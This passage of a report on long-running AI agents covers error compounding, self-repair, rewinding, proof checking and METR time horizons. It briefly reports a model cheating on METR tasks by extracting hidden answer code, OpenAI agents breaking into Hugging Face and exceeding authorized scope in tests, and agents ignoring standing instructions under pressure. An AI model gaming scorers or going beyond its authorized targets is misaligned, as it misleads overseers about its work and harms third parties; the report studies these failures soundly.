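| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 million |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

When the vote counted only sequences from the current position, success at n = 13 fell back to zero, so the different starting points were necessary.

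LEAD doesn't look ahead when all the first answers agree, so it misses errors they share. With n = 17, GPT-5.2's first answers agreed on wrong moves so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to collect 70 per move instead of 17. The success rate was then 80%, and each run used about 44 million tokens. They also found that different models struggle with largely different moves, so mixing models in one vote might catch some of these errors with fewer tokens.

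### Agents that review their own work

An agent that edits code or handles customer requests seldom has a fixed list of steps that each have one right answer. It often has to detect its own mistakes from the results of its actions.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, corrects its own errors during a task. The model ran as an agent on two benchmarks that require using software tools over many turns. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged which steps were wrong and whether the agent later corrected them.

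| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps with an error | 16.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Errors that the agent later repaired | 19.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| Runs with errors in which it repaired them all | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.2% |

The repaired share counts every error the agent ever repaired, however long it took, so it is not the same as r in the two-state model. Since four errors in five remained, these runs are closer to the model without repair. The exact figures depend on the judge, and larger models may do better.

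In one of Li and Cai's examples, a trained agent had to set a budget equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. It converted the sum to 2,857.14 dollars but entered 20,000 as the limit. On the next turn, it compared the two numbers and corrected the mistake. This error was easy to find because the right figure was already in the record. If the agent had misunderstood the request itself, it could well have repeated the misunderstanding when it reviewed its work.

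*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, similarly reports that self-correction does not reliably improve a model's reasoning without evidence from outside the model.

### Going back to an earlier state

An agent that notices a mistake may still be unable to undo it. It may have deleted a file or overwritten a database, and its context still contains the reasoning that led to the mistake.

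*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier point. The software saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks a checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. The software then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

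One experiment tested whether agents do better when they can rewind, using 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program reported the first unmet requirement, and the run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% when it could rewind. Rewinding helped a little on the tasks that normally took the fewest steps and much more on the others.

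The choice of checkpoint mattered in one task, where the agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then list a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. In each of two runs, GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library correctly but then used a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. The agent that could only continue from there made new broken files, but they did not match the originals. The agent that could rewind went back to just before the mistake, which restored the files and kept the repaired library. A third agent, which restarted from the beginning after each failure, recovered the files every time but lost the repairs, and it never met all the requirements in 26 attempts.

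Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent's record no longer matched its files.

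Zhuang and colleagues tested recovery more directly by resuming 50 failed runs, each with and without rewinding. The agents completed 30% of the tasks with rewinding and 8% without it.

Rewinding can't undo anything outside the working files, such as a sent message or a request to another company's server. The system also relies on outside feedback to detect that a run has stalled. The benchmark's hidden checklist supplied it here, but many real tasks have no equivalent. An error that breaks no tested requirement gives the agent no reason to go back.

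### Training agents to recover

An agent that can rewind won't necessarily use that ability well. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on four text-based environments with several reinforcement-learning methods, then tested it with and without a rewind command. The table compares GRPO, a standard method, with ReTRAIL, the method they developed.

| Environment | GRPO, no rewind | GRPO, rewind | ReTRAIL, no rewind | ReTRAIL, rewind |
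| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MineSweeper | 54.6% | 51.6% | 58.8% | 63.5% |
| Sokoban | 70.3% | 68.9% | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| ALFWorld | 91.3% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 48.9% | 47.5% | 56.7% | 62.0% |

The command slightly lowered GRPO's scores everywhere and raised ReTRAIL's. The largest gain was in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes and can't get one back out of a corner.

ReTRAIL trains the agent's actions by comparing different continuations from the same restored state and rewarding the better ones. It also trains the notes that the agent writes when it abandons an attempt. The reward for each note is the progress made after the rewind minus the progress of the abandoned attempt, so a note that leads to the same dead end gets no reward.

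Rewinding added 1.3 percentage points on short tasks and 7.8 on long ones. When Ye and colleagues also allowed up to three attempts, with a return to an earlier state after an outright failure, success on MineSweeper reached 95.3%. It was 69.7% when the context contained the raw record of the abandoned attempt instead of a note, which fits the earlier finding that failed attempts in the context mislead models. Success would probably be lower on other tasks, because in MineSweeper a model can learn where a mine is by hitting it and then rewind to before the hit.

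Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, trains agents to recover without a rewind command. It finds points where two attempts at the same task diverge and one ends better, and loops in which an agent repeats itself. A stronger model writes a hint about what went wrong, and the agent continues from a saved state with the hint in its context. Training then teaches the agent to make the same recovery without the hint. Like DAgger, ReflectPO trains the learner on states that its own mistakes led to, but it uses a reward for the final outcome instead of a teacher's labels.

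Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors that Qwen3-8B made but left the share it repaired almost unchanged. ReflectPO reduced errors further and raised the repaired share by about 2.5 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning. The average score on the two benchmarks rose from 39.6% to 41.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 45.4% with ReflectPO. Since the agent still left most of its errors unrepaired, the better scores probably came more from making fewer errors than from repairing a larger share of them.

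Both methods train the agent using scores from the training environment. If a mistake does not lower the score, training does not reward the agent for detecting it.

### Tests and proof checkers

An external check can find errors that the model itself would overlook. Suppose that a step is wrong with probability e, that a test catches a share c of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and that the agent makes a fresh attempt whenever a step fails. The share of accepted steps that are still wrong is

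e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.9, this is about 0.1%, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to nearly 690.

The timing of the test also matters. With a 1% error rate per step, only 0.66% of 500-step attempts contain no errors. If a perfect test ran only at the end, the agent would need about 150 attempts on average, or 76,000 steps. If the same test ran after every step, the agent would need about 505 steps.

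In practice, tests consistently miss some kinds of error. If a programming agent revises its code until the tests pass, the remaining faults are the ones the tests don't cover. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of agents' SWE-bench solutions passed because the tests were weak or the answers had leaked into the training data.

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules. In September 2026, OpenAI used Lean on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The proof showed that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to infinite speed in a finite time, which settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

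According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents reached the result 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the Lean version is public, so anyone can check it without trusting the company.

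In this account, the checker ran after the search had ended. OpenAI does not explain how the agents found errors during the 88 hours, though it mentions that they could run code and that it used its Codex tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The case is therefore evidence that a strict final check is useful, but it doesn't show that thousands of agents can work for days without mistakes. Most mistakes in a proof search only waste time, because the result depends on the one argument that passes the check.

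Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who used AI on closely related problems, applied the same check before publishing. They released three results with Lean-verified proofs shortly before OpenAI's announcement and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

Such checks used to take too much labor for most work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed about 132,800 hours to write OpenAI's 166-page proof in Lean. This is a rough extrapolation from the time it takes to formalize a textbook, and it counts hours of human labor, whereas the 17 hours are clock time, but the difference is still very large.

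A proof checker can't determine whether the statement it checks is the one people meant to prove. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes making that judgment as the crucial part of verification that humans must still do. People do sometimes formalize the wrong statement. In January 2026, months before OpenAI's proof, Lean users discussed a different formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem. One user remembered it as mostly AI-generated and thought the formal statement was wrong (Lean Zulip chat archive, 2026). If so, a proof of it could pass every check and still leave the real problem unsolved.

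## What this implies for long-running AI agents

Fixing a bug in a large program doesn't take a known number of steps, as sorting a list or moving a tower of disks does, because two agents can reach the same fix by very different routes. To compare the lengths of such tasks, researchers often measure how long each one takes a skilled person.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

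1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result.
2. It pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times.
3. An AI agent makes six separate attempts at each task.
4. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

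The curve is a straight line if we plot the log odds of success against the log of task length. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling the length roughly halved the odds. A success rate of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) fell to 67% (2 to 1) on tasks twice as long, and to 50% (1 to 1) on tasks four times as long.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. It was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

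Those are 27 hours of human work. An agent typically finishes a task several times faster than a person, partly because it takes fewer actions, so the horizon is a poor guide to the number of steps. Under the constant-error-rate formula, a 50% success rate on a 27-hour task would correspond to a step accuracy of 99.3% if the agent took 100 steps, and 99.93% if it took 1,000. METR also doesn't count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

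The exact horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

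### A constant chance of failure per hour

If an agent can do a day's work, why can't it do two days' work by working for a day twice? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of task time. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the constant-error-rate formula with human working time in place of steps:

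P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It works like a radioactive half-life, so the horizon for any other success rate p is T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5. If T₅₀ is 27 hours, the horizon is 8.7 hours at 80%, 4.1 hours at 90% and 23 minutes at 99%.

Ord thought the likely reason was that long tasks contain many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. That would also mean the agents of the time were not good at recovering from their mistakes.

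The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates. The GPT-5 figures are as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the Opus figures are METR's first estimates from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 80% horizon, METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

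METR's 80% horizon is shorter than predicted in all three cases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the difference is within the margin of error, but for Opus 4.6 it is more than fourfold. METR warns that its 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because its curve has only two parameters and so can't fit the top and bottom separately. One reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

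### Falling failure rates and mixtures of tasks

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. METR's human testers had a k of about 0.37.

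The table applies three curves to an agent with a 27-hour horizon. METR's curve uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, at which doubling a task's length halves the odds of success.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 54-hour tasks | Success on 108-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 25% | 6% |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 35% | 20% |
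| METR's curve | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 33% | 20% |

The last two curves fit METR's data about equally well and agree closely on long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by more than a factor of ten. Ord found a factor of 20 in his own comparison and concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

The falling failure rate in METR's data comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, not from tracking how the risk changes from hour to hour within a run. It therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail after surviving the first few hours. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve.

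Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 50 hours on the rest. On 10-hour tasks, it succeeds 3% of the time with the first kind and 87% with the second, for an average of 45%. On 50-hour tasks the average is 25%, whereas a single constant failure rate that gave 45% at 10 hours would give only 2% at 50. The agent's combined failure rate falls over time even though its failure rate on each kind of task stays constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

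There is good evidence for such a mixture. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of these tasks had been a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on the system and how long the task takes a human.

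So the falling curve is compatible with agents getting worse as a run goes on, as Sinha and colleagues found with running sums. It is also compatible with the tests in which accuracy fell faster than the constant-rate formula predicts, because each of those tests used one kind of task at different lengths.

### Where long runs break

A success rate doesn't reveal what went wrong. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, therefore built a benchmark called HORIZON and sorted the failures by cause. (They are a different group from Wang, Wen and colleagues, whose survival formula appeared in the first section.)

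The researchers measure a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. Finding and buying a pair of headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. An easy task therefore still counts as short even if an agent flounders for 50 actions. To lengthen a task, they either insert steps the agent can't skip, such as checks of file permissions, or combine several independent tasks into one. They used more than 700 tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and collected over 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

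Success rates dropped sharply once tasks passed a certain length. The drop came after only a slight increase in length for website tasks, and later for operating-system and database tasks. However, a sharp drop is weak evidence of compounding error. If an agent succeeds on 60% of single tasks, it will complete combinations of two, three and four tasks 36%, 22% and 13% of the time, even if no task affects another.

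The study sorts failures into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Environment | The columns of a database get new names, and the agent keeps using the old ones |
| Instruction | Told to put a block in a bowl of a different color, the agent puts it in a matching one |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data |
| History error accumulation | After a click fails, the agent repeats it over and over |
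| False assumption | The agent assumes that certain files belong to the user and doesn't check |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores an early instruction that is still in its context |
| Memory limitation | Earlier observations no longer fit in the context and drop out |

The first four categories, which cover mistakes in carrying out the task, made up 72.5% of failures. The other three, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent's design, made up 27.5%. Planning errors and memory problems became more prominent on longer tasks.

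These shares depend on a language model that read the runs and assigned the categories. On 40 failed runs, its agreement with one human expert was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two human experts was only 0.61. The model may therefore have matched one expert's way of separating the categories, and a different expert could have produced different shares.

#### How an early assumption spreads

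In one of the database examples, an agent builds an intermediate table early in a long analysis and fails to exclude deleted records. Every later calculation uses that table. Each query may be correct for its input, and each result may look plausible, but all the totals are too high, much as a running sum stays wrong after one addition error.

An agent working in an operating system might run a command that fails without an error message, record it as done, and issue further commands that depend on it. Here the first mistake does cause new ones, because the agent now has a false belief about the state of the computer.

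The "history error accumulation" category includes both of these cases and the agent that keeps repeating a failed click, but the three need different remedies. Checking the intermediate table would catch the first, and rereading the computer's state after each command would catch the second. The repeated click may be self-conditioning, and removing failed attempts from the context could reduce it.

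Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix the main causes of failure. Their experiment is a weak test of this because it didn't follow successive generations of models. They also report that the models' scores grew closer together on the longest tasks, but this would happen with any two models as their scores approached zero.

### Losing the original goal

An agent can also execute every step competently while moving away from what the user asked for, which researchers call goal drift. Chen and colleagues describe quiet goal drift as a typical failure on tasks that last hours.

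The clearest examples are in the catastrophic forgetting category. In one, a user tells an agent never to touch the payment tables in a database, and much later, during a routine cleanup, the agent proposes deleting an index on those tables. In another, from the email-based agent system OpenClaw, the owner told an agent never to answer requests from outside the organization. After hundreds of turns of ordinary internal mail, it answered a polite message from an outsider. Both instructions were still in the context, so a longer context window would not have helped.

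Another OpenClaw agent refused a request several times, then gave in after repeated emotional pressure. That pressure caused the drift, whereas in the other two cases the drift happened with the passage of time alone.

These cases show that drift happens but not how often. A more useful measure would be the share of runs that break an early instruction after 10, 100 and 1,000 turns, especially if the test varied the length of the record while keeping the final request the same. Serval's experiment suggests a simple remedy to include in such a test. Stating the correct count before every message kept a model's count right, and restating a rule before every action might work in the same way. Unlike a count, a rule stays the same throughout the run, so the surrounding software can repeat it without computing anything.

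### What short tests can show

Developers usually judge whether an agent can work for a week by testing it on shorter tasks and extrapolating. The evidence suggests that this can overestimate or underestimate the agent's reliability. On a single repetitive procedure, accuracy tends to stay high and then fall faster than short tests would predict. On a varied set of tasks, the easy ones keep the average success rate up, so a constant failure rate fitted to short tasks predicts too little success on long ones.

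The time a task takes people also isn't a uniform measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to expect the same pattern in tasks longer than 30 hours, the longest in the data.

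Some features of long projects don't appear in short tests. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require working with others.

The test also has to measure the work the user wants done. METR (2026) found that its horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. It detected these attempts more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An automatic scorer would count such a run as a success even though a user would not.

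A longer test, such as a 27-hour task, gives very little information for the effort if it is scored only as a pass or a fail at the end. Chen and colleagues report that researchers increasingly score the individual steps instead. Scoring steps can also show whether errors become more frequent late in a run, which METR's horizons can't show.

### Median success and dependable success

A 50% horizon can be enough when checking the result is quick. If a person can check 27 hours' worth of work in one hour, an agent that succeeds half the time still saves a lot of labor. If the only way to check is to redo the work, the agent saves no labor. METR notes that some hard-to-verify tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

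No one has measured horizons at that level. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. A simple calculation gives the same number. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 tasks in a row with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a perfect score on 300 tasks is just enough to suggest that the true failure rate is below 1%.

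The task suite METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. An agent that completed all 31 could still plausibly fail 9% of the time on tasks of that length. Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost flawless scoring. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The three curves above put the 99% horizon of a 27-hour agent anywhere from 1.4 to 23 minutes, and we can't tell from the data which is closest. Anyone who promises reliability based on a published horizon could therefore be far off. A company that needs the 99% horizon will have to measure it on its own tasks, where it can collect hundreds of short runs cheaply.

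### Mistakes that can't be undone

METR scores each run as a success or a failure, so an agent that gives up without doing damage gets the same score as one that deletes a customer's data. For deployment, the difference between these failures can matter more than the average error rate.

Suppose two hypothetical agents each work for 500 steps. Agent A makes a mistake on 2% of steps but can always repair it. Agent B makes a mistake on only 0.5% of steps, but one in ten of its mistakes is permanent. On average, A makes 10 mistakes per run and B makes 2.5, but B has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.9995^500) of making at least one permanent mistake. Halving the rate of B's repairable mistakes would not change that chance. In the imitation-learning bounds, recoverability captures this difference between repairable and permanent mistakes.

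The agent that deleted its backup too early had only put two steps in the wrong order. Had it reversed them, an error in copying would have been easy to repair. It therefore makes sense to put the strictest checks on the few actions that software can't reverse, such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. Rewinding and quick retries can fix many other errors.

Developers can also reduce this risk through training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But as with the 99% horizon, a score of zero can't rule out a small rate. After 100 clean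 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%.

### Copies that fail together

Running several copies of an agent is a good way to improve reliability when their errors are independent, but METR's results for GPT-5 show why it may help less than expected.

If a perfect check picks out any successful attempt and each copy independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of three copies will succeed 87.5% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 99.9% of the time. With the split that METR found, and a 50% chance of success on the mixed third of tasks, three copies succeed on 62.5% of all tasks and ten copies on 66.6%. Adding more copies can't raise the success rate above two-thirds, because every copy fails on one third of the tasks.

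A vote among copies of one model has the same weakness, as the checkers puzzle showed. Mixing different models may help less than it seems, because models trained on similar data may share blind spots.

Shared errors also change the risk for a company that runs many agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain serious mistake this month. If the mistakes are independent, about 10 agents make it, and the company can plan for that. If they all come from one flaw that a software update would trigger, the average is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. Introducing agents or updates in small groups limits the damage from a shared flaw, because the company can find the flaw in the first group.

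### Whether rapid progress makes the worry temporary

The opposing view is that these are problems of current models, and that horizons are growing too quickly for them to matter for long. The growth is well established. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, estimated it at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is still almost exactly tenfold a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, but by March considered it much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to that forecast, though it was measured on a harder set of tasks.

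Under a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or about six doublings behind it. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents would complete 27-hour tasks with 99% reliability about 22 months from now. With k = 0.6, the gap is about ten doublings, or three years. On either estimate, the failures people worry about on today's tasks would be temporary.

But users will probably give better agents longer tasks. Under a constant failure rate, an agent with a 99% horizon of 27 hours would have a 50% horizon of nearly 1,900 hours, or most of a working year. Ord notes that newer models have lower failure rates overall but about the same k, so the ratio between the length of task an agent can do half the time and the length it can do dependably hasn't shrunk. Someone who always gives agents tasks near their current 50% horizon will see about half of those tasks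 fail, however much the agents improve.

Perhaps 99% is also an unfair standard, since people's success rates fall on longer tasks too. According to Ord's reading of the data, METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and a little over 20% of the time at 12 hours. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a 2026 forum post, argues that horizons at a fixed success rate therefore probably understate how quickly AI is approaching human performance. This is a fair point about comparisons with people, but it is less reassuring about unattended work, because METR's testers often failed for reasons unrelated to their ability, and an employee who gets stuck on a long project can usually ask for help.

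The bigger uncertainty is whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November tests also had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees.

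However, gaps between kinds of work can close. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Epoch AI once reported that the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes each. GPT-6 Astra now scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to that test.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a different index.

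A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real research work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's METR-style level in about a year and a half. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, but if the slower growth continued, horizons on checkable tasks would become a worse guide to real work each year.
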